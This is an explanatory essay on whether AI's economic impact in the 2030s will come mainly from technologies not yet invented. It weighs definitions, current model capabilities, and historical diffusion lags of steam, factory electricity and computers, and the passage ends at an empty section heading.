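# Will AI's impact in the 2030s come mainly from technologies not yet invented?

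## What the question asks and what counts as a new invention

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human thought, such as writing, programming or reading an X-ray. Forecasters who agree that AI will change the 2030s disagree about which AI will cause most of the change. Ethan Mollick, co-director of the Wharton School's generative AI laboratory, told Knowledge at Wharton in late 2025 that even if AI development stopped that day, people would still face ten years of disruption. Paul Saffo (2025), a Silicon Valley technology forecaster, wrote that "the most important causal factors have yet to occur."

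Both could be right. Today's AI might cause ten years of upheaval and still account for well under half of AI's impact on the next decade, if later technologies do even more. Saffo's remark is about "causal factors", which could include a new law or a change of habit as well as an invention. He writes that a century and a half ago everyone predicted the horseless carriage but no one predicted the traffic jam. Traffic jams came about because enough people drove a machine that already existed, not because anyone invented them. A forecaster could therefore accept everything Saffo says and still expect the AI of 2026 to account for most of the impact.

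Other predictions do concern inventions. In *How AI Can Bring On a Second Industrial Revolution*, a TED talk from about ten years ago, Kevin Kelly predicted that the most popular AI product 20 years from then "has not been invented yet." The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that AI models can't learn on the job, meaning that experience in use doesn't lastingly improve them, and that their value will jump once somebody makes this possible. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can.) Kelly is talking about a product and Patel about a way of building AI, and it matters a good deal which of these counts as an invention.

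### What current AI is and what it can do

Most of the AI in dispute is built on large language models, which are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable values called weights, and a large language model has a vast number of them. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text. It predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right fragment more likely next time. Further training rewards useful answers and correct solutions to problems. After a company releases the model, the weights usually stay fixed. The software around the model may keep notes, but a user's corrections don't change the weights for the next conversation, which is the gap Patel complains about.

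An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model produces a step, such as a command to edit a file or search the web. The program carries out the step, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again until the task is finished or the program reaches a set limit. This lets an agent open a spreadsheet and fix it, rather than only answer questions about it as a chatbot would.

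The evaluation group METR tracks these systems by their time horizon. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, meaning they succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite it as a sign that an explosion in capabilities is already under way. Models do less well on work that calls for judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful,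 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by reward works best where a computer can tell success from failure, which is easy for a program or a proof but hard for the choice of a research direction.

### Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion

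A capable AI model has no effect until somebody uses it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, bases its account of AI's future on this point, and its terms are useful here. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do. Innovation is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. For disruptive technologies, diffusion may require new company structures, norms and laws.

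Narayanan gives an example of each stage in a set of slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Large language models are the invention, and a code editor with AI built in is an innovation. The slides divide diffusion into two steps, early adoption and adaptation. In early adoption, individuals use AI to make simple apps for themselves. The example of adaptation is "extreme personalization". Adaptation can't be bought as a product, because it consists of people and firms changing what they do.

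Adoption here means use, not availability, and a widely available technology may be little used. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, gives the example of the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1 percent of users were using them on any given day. Headline figures for use can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it came to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Both figures are old for this field, but the distinction between availability and use still holds, and it is the basis of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI's largest effects will take decades to arrive.

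The word "invention" is ambiguous even in this scheme. The essay defines an invention as a new method, so a bigger model built the old way would not seem to count. Yet the slides label the same stage "Methods / capabilities", and a bigger model certainly has new capabilities. A reviewer at the law journal Jotwell, explaining the scheme to lawyers, uses the next version of a large language model as the example of an invention, and a legal research tool built on it as the innovation. Neither use is a mistake, but a forecaster who follows the reviewer will count nearly every model of the 2030s as a future invention, while one who follows the essay's definition may count very few.

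### Four classes and two readings

Sorting the sources of AI's impact into four classes gets round the ambiguity.

Existing systems are the AI models and products that companies had released by December 2026, and any uses people later find for them. For example, if a hospital in 2033 builds a scheduling service on a model from 2026, the service is an innovation in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and its effects count as effects of existing systems.

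Successor systems are later models that developers build with methods already known in December 2026. A new AI method is a way of building or training AI that did not exist in working form at that date. Learning on the job would be an example, if it comes to work as Patel hopes. An AI-assisted invention is a technology outside AI, such as a drug or a material, that AI helps to invent. A fusion reactor that physicists would have built just as soon without AI does not count as part of AI's impact, even if it greatly changes the 2030s.

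The strict reading of "not yet invented" counts only new AI methods and AI-assisted inventions. The loose reading also counts successor systems. The shares in the table are made up to show how the choice of reading affects the answer.

| Class | Example | Strict reading | Loose reading | Made-up share of AI's impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing systems | A 2026 model in a 2033 scheduling service | Invented | Invented | 30% |
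| Successor systems | A larger model of 2029, trained the 2026 way | Invented | Not yet invented | 40% |
| New AI methods | Learning on the job, once it works | Not yet invented | Not yet invented | 20% |
| AI-assisted inventions | A drug that AI helped chemists find | Not yet invented | Not yet invented | 10% |

With these numbers, technologies not yet invented account for 30 percent of the impact on the strict reading and 70 percent on the loose one, so two forecasters could agree about every event of the decade and still give opposite answers. If successor systems account for a large share of the impact, which is plausible at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the definition determines the answer before any evidence comes in.

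Both readings are defensible. On the strict reading, a successor system is not a new invention, because an engineer in December 2026 could write down how to build it and would lack only the chips, data and money. It is already invented, somewhat as next year's larger wind turbine is. The loose reading counts the system as new because nobody can use it yet and its larger size may let it do different work. A model that finishes a week's work is a different thing to an employer from one that finishes an hour's, even if the same recipe produced both. The strict reading suits someone who wants to know whether AI research still needs new ideas, while someone deciding whether to plan around the products now on sale needs the loose one.

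Kelly's remark suggests a third, even looser reading, in which every new product is a new invention. His formula for the next 10,000 start-up companies was to "take x and add AI", much as farmers once took a hand pump and added electricity. If each smart pump counts as an invention, then almost all of AI's impact in the 2030s will come from things not yet invented. The same could be said of every earlier industrial decade, so the question would no longer be interesting. That is a good reason to classify new products built on old models as existing systems.

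### Hard cases

Each reading relies on a different distinction that is hard to draw. The strict reading requires telling a successor system from a new method, and the loose reading requires telling an existing system from a successor.

Scaling, as Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* explains it, means making models larger and training them on more data with more computing power. A model that differs from its predecessor only in these ways is a successor system, even if its abilities astonish the people who trained it. But real models rarely differ only in scale. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Each release therefore also changes the method slightly, and many such changes might together amount to a new invention.

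One workable test is to imagine a competent team with the methods of December 2026 and unlimited computing power, data and money. A system is a successor if that team could have built it, and rests on a new method if not. Researchers can sometimes approximate this test afterwards by retraining a model without the new ingredient and seeing which abilities it loses, although few would pay to do this at the largest scale. Narayanan and Kapoor offer another guide, which they call the ladder of generality. Each rung reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a computer to do a new task. Machine learning was a rung because programmers could collect examples instead of devising the logic for every task. Learning on the job would plausibly be another, since an employer could train a model by correcting it, as people train a new colleague.

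The strict reading also has trouble with ideas published years before they worked. Papers on how a network might keep learning while in use go back decades, so in one sense somebody has already invented learning on the job. Patel's account of an earlier advance shows why the date of the idea is the wrong one to use. Training a model on math and coding problems with checkable answers sounds simple, but two years passed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o1, its first model built around that approach. Much of the work was engineering and ruling out alternatives. An invention should therefore be dated from its first working form, so an idea from 1995 that first works in 2031 counts as a new AI method of 2031.

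"Working" is a matter of degree. Patel doesn't expect a grand announcement that learning on the job is solved. He thinks companies will release a broken early version long before any AI learns as a person does. A forecaster therefore has to write down a threshold, such as a model's skill at an ordinary office job continuing to rise over six months of feedback from the people it works for. Without a threshold, two people looking at the same half-working product in 2030 will date the invention years apart. Trade secrets are a smaller difficulty, because a method that a company secretly had working in December 2026 is not new by this definition, but outsiders may only learn of it much later.

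A lower price can greatly increase a model's impact even if its abilities stay the same. Suppose a firm pays a clerk 2 dollars to check an invoice. A model that does the job equally well for 3 dollars has no effect on the firm, but at 30 cents it takes over the work. If the price fell because the same weights now run on cheaper chips, the effect belongs to existing systems. If it fell because the developer trained a smaller model that matches the old one, the effect belongs to successor systems. On the loose reading, the same saving counts as the effect of a new invention in the second case but not the first, though the firm has no reason to care which occurred. The strict reading avoids this problem because both existing and successor systems count as invented.

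A better agent program around an unchanged model raises the same kind of difficulty. Between 2026 and 2030 programmers will surely write better software for giving models tools, splitting up long tasks and checking results, and the same model will then do things that the 2026 product could not. Since existing systems include later uses, this gain counts as theirs, so long as the program relies on known techniques. If the program contained a new way of storing experience that made a fixed model improve at its job month after month, that would be a new AI method, even if nobody had changed the weights. Some people will find the first ruling too generous to existing systems, and they have a point, because a forecaster who credits an old model with four years of other people's software will get a higher figure for existing systems than one who freezes the software as well. Either choice is defensible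 if the forecaster states it.

### What "transformative", "mainly" and "the 2030s" have to mean

A transformative impact is a change in output and work at least as large as the one electricity brought. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of an article from the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, notes that American output per person has grown unusually steadily, by about 2 percent a year, for 150 years. Those years include the whole of electrification, so if "transformative" meant a visible jump in the growth rate, electricity would not qualify.

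The most likely explanation is that electricity helped keep growth at 2 percent when it would otherwise have slowed, as older sources of growth ran down. A forecaster who watches only the growth rate could therefore miss a transformation. The impact to measure is the difference between the economy with AI and the economy as it would have been without it. Nobody can observe the second, so every estimate depends on a model or a comparison.

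Economists also differ widely on how much growth counts as transformative. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. The paper calls the extreme one "transformative". In that path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline and add that even this would be "massive". Over ten years, an economy that grows at 2 percent a year becomes 22 percent larger. At 4.5 percent it becomes 55 percent larger, and at 15 percent it quadruples. A forecaster who calls only 15 percent growth transformative would not use the word for a decade of growth that Moll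 and Imas would consider massive.

The definition of impact includes work as well as output, because a large change in who works and who gets paid would matter even if growth were disappointing. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, for example, workers' share of all income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and almost 20 percent of those in cognitive jobs are out of work. The definition still leaves out other effects that people will care about, such as friendship with chatbots, which Saffo discusses for much of his essay. Those effects may prove just as important, but there is no common unit for adding them to the rest.

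"Mainly" means more than half of AI's impact. In the made-up table, successor systems are the largest class at 40 percent, but they don't account for most of the change. The share that comes from later technology is also separate from the size of the total impact. Existing systems could be transformative by themselves and supply only a third of the total. Mollick would then be right about the disruption, but the impact would still come mainly from later technology. AI's impact could also be disappointingly small and come mostly from the models of 2026.

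A forecast for "the 2030s" must specify either a year or an average over the decade, and the kind of average can change the answer. Suppose existing systems supply 80 percent of AI's impact in 2030 and their share falls in equal steps to 30 percent in 2039. Their simple average share is 55 percent, a majority. But if AI's total impact also grows in equal steps to ten times its 2030 level by 2039, the later years count for more, and existing systems supply only about 47 percent of the decade's total. The choice of a single year matters too, because existing systems supply most of the impact in 2030 but not in 2039. In June 2025, Patel estimated a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. If that is roughly right, new AI methods would contribute little at the start of the decade but could account for most of AI's impact by the end.

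### The frozen-progress estimate

Mollick's remark contains the most useful tool for separating the impact of old AI from that of new AI. If AI never improved again after December 2026, companies would still sell the models they have, and people would still learn to use them, build products on them, and rewrite rules and job descriptions around them. The frozen-progress estimate is the impact that existing systems would have in that world by, say, 2035. If it were 6 percent of output, and a forecaster expected 20 percent with continued improvement, later technology would account for the other 14 points, or 70 percent of the total. It is a separate problem, requiring some arithmetic, to divide the credit when a 2031 model takes over a task that a 2026 model could have done.

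A frozen-progress estimate should specify what is frozen. It will be higher if chips keep getting cheaper and agent programs keep improving. Research also continues under the freeze. Chemists can still use 2026 models to find a drug in 2032, and both readings of the question count that AI-assisted invention as not yet invented. An estimate that includes such discoveries credits them to existing systems, so it should list them separately.

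People who have tried the thought experiment disagree widely. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said on Patel's podcast in 2025 that white-collar tasks should be automated within five years "even if AI progress totally stalls". He argued that the work is so valuable, and data on it so easy to collect, that companies would train models for one task after another. Strictly, this is a forecast about successor systems built by a known recipe, which shows how easily the classes are confused in conversation. Patel replied that under a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools on language models to help produce his show, and he still hired people, because a person learns his preferences over months and a model does not. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then sending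 them away and writing notes on their mistakes for the next student, who could not learn to play that way however good the notes were.

They differ over why firms do not already get more out of AI. If the cause is mostly slow diffusion, existing systems will still have a large effect as they spread, and the frozen-progress estimate should be high. Patel thinks the cause lies in the models, and in *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025) he calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities". He thinks much of the impact depends on a new AI method and would not come from years of reorganizing offices around the old models.

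Patel's figure of a quarter assumes that AI stays as it was in June 2025, when the best models managed tasks of an hour or two. The models of December 2026 manage tasks more than ten times as long, at least where a computer can check the answer, so his figure would probably be too low if AI stopped improving then. It is hard to say how much too low, because a time horizon measures the length of task a model can finish on its first attempt, and Patel's complaint was that models do no better on the hundredth.

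## How long earlier technologies took to have their effect

Patel's explanation for slow impact and the diffusion explanation both apply to earlier technologies. The machines often didn't work well at first, and firms took decades to rearrange their work around them. Economic historians have estimated the delay for the steam engine, electric power in factories, and the computer. These three are the usual comparisons for AI because they are general purpose technologies, meaning that they have many uses, leave a lot of room for improvement, and pay off most in combination with other innovations.

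### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and for sixty years it made almost no difference to British growth. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) measures steam's contribution by growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. Crafts calculates the effect of giving workers more power by multiplying the growth of steam horsepower per worker by the share of national income that came from steam engines. Between 1870 and 1910, horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year and income from the engines was 2.2 percent of national income, so the extra power added about 0.09 percentage points a year to growth. Cheaper power, which freed resources for other uses, added another 0.05 points a year over the same period.

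With railways included, steam contributed 0.01 percentage points a year up to 1800, 0.02 from 1800 to 1830, 0.20 from 1830 to 1850, and a peak of 0.38 from 1850 to 1870. Crafts first put the lag after Watt at about 80 years. The journal version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), dates the peak to about 100 years after Watt. Both estimates fall within the 1850–70 peak.

Watt's steam engine was too expensive for most jobs. In a Lancashire cotton mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and a water wheel was still better value for many purposes. Watt's engines ran at low pressure. Arthur Woolf built high-pressure engines in Cornwall early in the nineteenth century, because coal was so expensive for the tin mines there that burning less of it was worth the trouble. Textile mills had no reason to adopt them until the Lancashire boiler appeared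 in the early 1840s. For the same work, engines before Watt's burned 30 pounds of coal, Watt's burned 12.5, the high-pressure engines of mid-century burned 5, and those of the early 1900s burned 2. By 1870, a horsepower cost the mill £8 a year.

Crafts's figures also give a rough split of steam's effect between Watt's engine and later ones. Multiplying the yearly contribution of stationary engines by the length of each period gives about 10 percentage points of growth between 1760 and 1910. About 8 of those points came after 1850, when high-pressure engines were spreading. High pressure doesn't account for all 8, since more mills would have bought low-pressure engines in time. But at £20 a horsepower, most of the later buyers would probably have stayed with water or muscle. If engineers had stopped improving steam in 1800, a frozen-progress estimate would have correctly predicted a small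 effect.

### Factory electricity

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). Electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power for driving factory machines in 1899. Their share reached 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929.

The effect on productivity came suddenly. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and capital used) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades and then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause was probably something they had in common. Paul David had made the delay famous among economists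 in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), where he gave it as a reason to be patient with computers.

Devine explains the delay by describing how factories distributed power. A steam engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shaft to the machines. The shaft and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows beneath the shaft. The first factories to buy large electric motors used them to turn the same shaft. This saved some fuel, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product. In the 1890s some firms began to give each group of machines its own motor and short shaft. A few put a motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive.

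Unit drive let managers place machines in the order in which the work moved. It cleared space overhead for cranes, let in light, and confined a breakdown to one machine. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor who had collected manufacturers' reports, said that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have put in electric drive even if it used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

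Few owners would scrap a working factory to get these gains, and one shoe factory in Maine kept its electrically driven line shaft until 1962. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines to take a motor. Power companies had to grow until they could sell electricity for less than a factory spent making its own, which depended partly on the steam turbine and alternating current. David and Wright add a cause that had little to do with electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. Electricity therefore doesn't account for the whole surge, and nobody has cleanly separated its share.

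Early electric motors contributed little here too. Before 1885, direct-current motors usually produced less than one horsepower. The factories of the 1920s relied on better motors, including the alternating-current motor that Nikola Tesla invented in 1888, and on unit drive and large power stations. All of these existed in working form by the early 1900s. A forecaster in 1919 could have seen nearly all the inventions that would transform factories in the 1920s already operating somewhere.

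### Computers

ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, went into service in 1946. Forty years later the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which economists have called the productivity paradox ever since. American productivity growth picked up briefly in the second half of the 1990s, but *Fourth industrial revolution and productivity growth* (2021) describes a renewed slowdown across the developed world in the decades that followed.

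Crafts thinks, in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, that the real puzzle is why economists expected more from computers sooner. The American figures in Crafts's study of steam, which come from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, support this view. Between 1974 and 1990, when the paradox was most puzzling, information and communications technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. That was half of all the growth, and well above steam's contribution in its best period. Statisticians' more generous way of measuring computer prices accounts for perhaps 0.2 points of the gap between computers and steam, which still leaves computers ahead. From 1996 to 2001, the technology contributed 1.79 of the 2.43 points of annual growth.

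Computers, like electricity before them, were contributing a good deal to growth even though overall growth had not visibly jumped. Crafts points out that growth accounting can't show how fast productivity would have grown without computers, because firms might have invested the money in something else.

Almost none of the computer's effect came from machines like ENIAC. In 1949 Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market for computers, and people now quote him as a joke. The economist Rosenberg argues in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that Watson was nearly right about the computers of his time. His mistake was not accounting for the transistor, the integrated circuit and, from about 1970, the microprocessor, which puts a computer's processor on a single chip.

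### When to start the clock

People often cite these cases to say that a major technology takes about 40 years to have its effect, a figure that depends on which machine they count as the invention.

| Technology | Start of the clock | Effect | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | Peak contribution, from 1850 | 80 years |
| Steam | Lancashire boiler, early 1840s | Peak contribution, from 1850 | 10 years |
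| Factory electricity | Michael Faraday's discovery of induction, 1831 | Productivity surge, from 1919 | 90 years |
| Factory electricity | Edison's first sales of power, 1882 | Productivity surge, from 1919 | 40 years |
| Computers | ENIAC, 1946 | Productivity revival, from 1996 | 50 years |
| Computers | Microprocessor, about 1970 | Productivity revival, from 1996 | 25 years |

Forecasters have just as much choice about where to start counting for AI. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958. A forty-year lag from then ends in 1998, when there was no AI boom to speak of, while the same lag from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 ends in 2062. A ten-year lag from ChatGPT, like the one between the Lancashire boiler and steam's effect, ends in 2032. A forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing which technology to count from, and people who already have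 a view about AI will tend to choose one that supports it.

The most defensible starting point for measuring the lag is the first version that was good enough and cheap enough for ordinary buyers, such as the high-pressure steam engine with a good boiler, or the microprocessor. But people can usually identify this version only afterwards. If the AI of 2026 is already good enough, the short lags apply to it. If Patel is right that it lacks something essential, today's models are closer to Watt's engine, and the lag before the effect that matters hasn't begun.

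Railways show how quickly a technology can affect the economy once the machine is ready. The first major line, from Liverpool to Manchester, opened in 1830. By 1855 the capital in British railways equaled 30 percent of a year's national output. Between 1850 and 1870 railways added 0.26 percentage points a year to productivity growth, more than twice as much as all the country's stationary steam engines. They had this effect quickly even though building them took a great deal of land, iron and labor.

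### Why improvement can slow adoption

In all three cases the technology improved while it was spreading, and Rosenberg thinks this is normal. New technologies tend to start out primitive and find most of their uses as engineers improve them. He reports that surveys of American companies found around 80 percent of research and development money went into improving existing products. Hall (2003), reviewing research on diffusion, also notes Rosenberg's point that what people learn about an innovation by using it in new settings leads to improvements in the original.

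Some of the improvement has to come from a different invention. Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first saw no point in patenting the laser, because light had never been important in communications. To see its value, they would have needed to foresee glass fibers clear enough to carry a telephone signal, which nobody had when the first lasers appeared in the early 1960s. The best transatlantic cable in 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, and the first fiber-optic one, laid in 1988, carried 40,000. It makes little sense to divide that increase between the laser and the fiber, since neither was of much use for carrying calls without the other. The same problem will arise whenever a new AI method makes an old model more useful.

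Expected improvement also gives buyers a reason to wait, an argument Rosenberg made in the 1970s and developed in *On technological expectations* (1983). Suppose a system costs a firm $100,000 and would save it $30,000 a year for the next five years. Buying now gives a net gain of $50,000. If the firm expects the price to halve next year, it does better to wait, because it would lose $30,000 in savings but pay $50,000 less, for a net gain of $70,000. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) tested this argument on firms' buying decisions and found support for it.

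Expected improvements make it harder to judge existing AI by how few people use it. Firms can rent a model by the month, so they risk little by subscribing, but rebuilding a department around the model is expensive, and a manager who expects a much better one next year may well put it off. If AI stopped improving, that reason for delay would disappear, and firms might adopt the 2026 models faster than they do now. This raises the estimate of how much impact AI would have without further progress. The steam and computer cases lower that estimate, because later versions of both technologies had most of the effect. History alone doesn't settle which effect is larger for AI.

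### Averages across many technologies

Economists have also studied much larger sets of cases than the three famous ones, which are a thin basis for a forecast. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and that they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

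Most countries have no record of when a technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from the shape of the growth curve. Use of a technology typically rises steeply after it arrives and more gently later. If use in one country is still climbing steeply after it has leveled off in others, that country probably adopted the technology late. In a draft of their paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) report that this method gave precise and plausible estimates for about two-thirds of 1,278 country-technology pairs.

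The draft's average was 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, so the average is a poor guide to any single technology. Differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variation, while differences between countries explained only 18 percent. A forecaster therefore gains more from knowing what kind of technology AI is than from knowing which country will use it.

The average also measures something different from the lags in the table above. It includes many poor countries that got each technology late, so it is too long for the United States. But it only measures the time until a country first uses a technology, and the large gains can come decades later, as they did with electricity in American factories. These two errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

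Later studies find similar averages in larger samples. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) covers 25 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 42 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the list to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and finds an average of 41 years. Its more useful finding is that the lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000.

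Part of that fall may reflect how recent the newer technologies are. A technology invented in 2005 can't yet have taken 40 years to reach anyone, so its slowest adopters are hard to observe. But Comin and Hobijn found the trend throughout their two centuries of data, so it began long before the internet. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use have converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. A forecaster who applied the old 45-year average to AI would be ignoring this trend toward faster adoption.

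*The Diffusion of New Technologies*, by Aakash Kalyani, Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, tracks new technologies within the United States by searching job advertisements for phrases that first appeared in influential patents. Hiring for a new technology starts in a few places and takes decades to spread across the country. The early jobs go mostly to highly educated people, and the later ones require less schooling. Job advertisements are better evidence of real use than press releases because the employer has to pay someone, but they miss technologies that existing staff pick up without any new hiring, which may include language models.

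### Buxton's rule and the "tire tracks" chart

These studies follow inventions forward. Bill Buxton, a computer scientist who spent many years at Microsoft Research, instead worked backward from successful technologies to a rule of thumb he calls the long nose of innovation: whatever will matter in ten years is already about ten years old. The nose is the long, low stretch of a growth curve before it turns upward. Douglas Engelbart's laboratory built a computer mouse in the 1960s, but most office workers first used one in the 1980s or 1990s. If Buxton is right, forecasters should be able to find the important technologies of the 2030s among the laboratory projects and minor products of 2026.

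The US National Research Council reached a similar conclusion with a chart known in computing as the "tire tracks" for its parallel lines. For each field, such as networking or computer graphics, the lines show when there was university research, company research, products and finally a billion-dollar industry. The industry usually appears ten years or more after the first research. The council made the chart to defend public spending on research, so it would have had no reason to include a field in which a company had an idea and sold it the following year.

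Both start from technologies that succeeded, which is an obvious objection if the question is whether a particular ten-year-old technology will succeed. A list of successes can't answer that, because the failures were once ten years old too, and Rosenberg notes that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. But looking only at successes is the right way to estimate what share of the 2030s' impact will come from things already invented, since that depends on how old the successful technologies are, as long as the list includes technologies that had their effect quickly.

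Some earlier technologies developed quickly. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in late 1895, and doctors were using them within months. Physicists split the uranium atom in 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945. In 1940 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences judged a gas turbine for aircraft impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Rosenberg recounts that within a year British engineers were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

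Buxton's rule is also hard to prove wrong, because almost every successful technology has some ancestor that is at least ten years old. Albert Einstein worked out the physics behind the laser in 1916, more than four decades before anybody built one. If the theory counts as the invention, the laser easily fits the rule, but a forecaster in 1916 could not have done much with the theory. Under the strict reading, each invention dates from its first working form, which makes the test harder.

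Current AI fails that test, at least in part. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2017. A forecaster applying Buxton's rule in 2016 would have correctly listed neural networks but could not have listed the transformer. ChatGPT reached the public five years after the transformer paper, and by 2026 more than a billion people were using AI.

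### What the record implies for a ten-year horizon

For the 2030s, the lag from invention to effect matters less than whether the inventions behind a technology's large effect already existed at the start of the period in which it occurred. The table shows whether they did for the peak periods of steam, electricity and computers, and for AI's last ten years. The answers under the loose reading are rough judgments.

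| Period | Main source of the effect | Strict reading: invented by the start? | Loose reading: did versions available at the start supply most of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1850–70 | High-pressure engines, railways | Yes | About half |
| American factories, 1919–29 | Unit drive, power stations | Yes | Probably |
| American computers, 1996–2001 | Cheaper, faster chips | Mostly | No |
| AI, 2016–26 | Language models | No | No |

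The "about half" for steam comes from the growth accounts. Of the 0.38 points a year that steam contributed in 1850–70, 0.18 came from using more steam power and 0.20 from better and cheaper steam power. Since many of the added engines were themselves new designs, half if anything overstates the share due to the machines of 1850. The answer for computers depends on how quickly chips improved. A firm that bought a computer in 2001 got a far better machine for its money than it would have in 1995, and Crafts says steam had nothing like Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip.

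On the strict reading, the inventions already existed in three of the four cases. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from so few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It gives four out of six, or about 67 percent, as the chance that methods already working in 2026 will account for most of AI's impact over the following decade. On the loose reading, counting steam as half a success, the rule gives about 42 percent for existing systems. Four cases are too few to give much confidence in either estimate, and replacing one would change it noticeably.

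The cases also come from periods when the technology was clearly having its effect, so the percentages apply only if the 2030s turn out to be such a period for AI. The percentages also leave out inventions made with AI's help, such as new drugs, which have no counterpart in the cases of the steam engine and the electric motor. Of the four cases, the computer is a better guide than the electric motor because AI has been improving at least as fast as chips did, and this supports a figure below 42 percent on the loose reading.

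Only the most recent case, which concerns AI itself, goes against the strict reading. A forecaster who gives it extra weight will lower their estimate from 67 percent, perhaps to 50 percent. The 2030s end thirteen years after December 2026. A new AI method that first worked in 2030 could still dominate the last years of the decade if it spread as quickly as the transformer did, but if it spread as slowly as electricity did in factories, it would not have its main effect until about 2070.

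## How earlier forecasts dealt with inventions that did not yet exist

A forecaster in 2016 could not have described the transformer, because anyone able to describe it properly would have invented it. The philosopher Karl Popper generalized this argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that new knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can work out today what scientists will discover only tomorrow, because working it out would mean discovering it today. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

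Popper's argument rules out less than it seems to. He accepted that it leaves room for conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what a tax will do. It also applies best to inventions whose central idea is missing. Engineers have known the principle of a fusion power station for decades and still can't build a profitable one, so a forecaster can name it in advance and argue about when it will arrive. Forecasters can do the same for AI that learns on the job.

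A forecaster can estimate how much of the total impact will come from inventions that nobody can name yet, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Popper's argument doesn't rule out this kind of estimate, but the estimate will be rough. The insurer has records of many thousands of similar houses, while the history of technology offers only a few comparable periods, and one invention can matter more than all the others put together.

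### The 1937 report and the argument from delay

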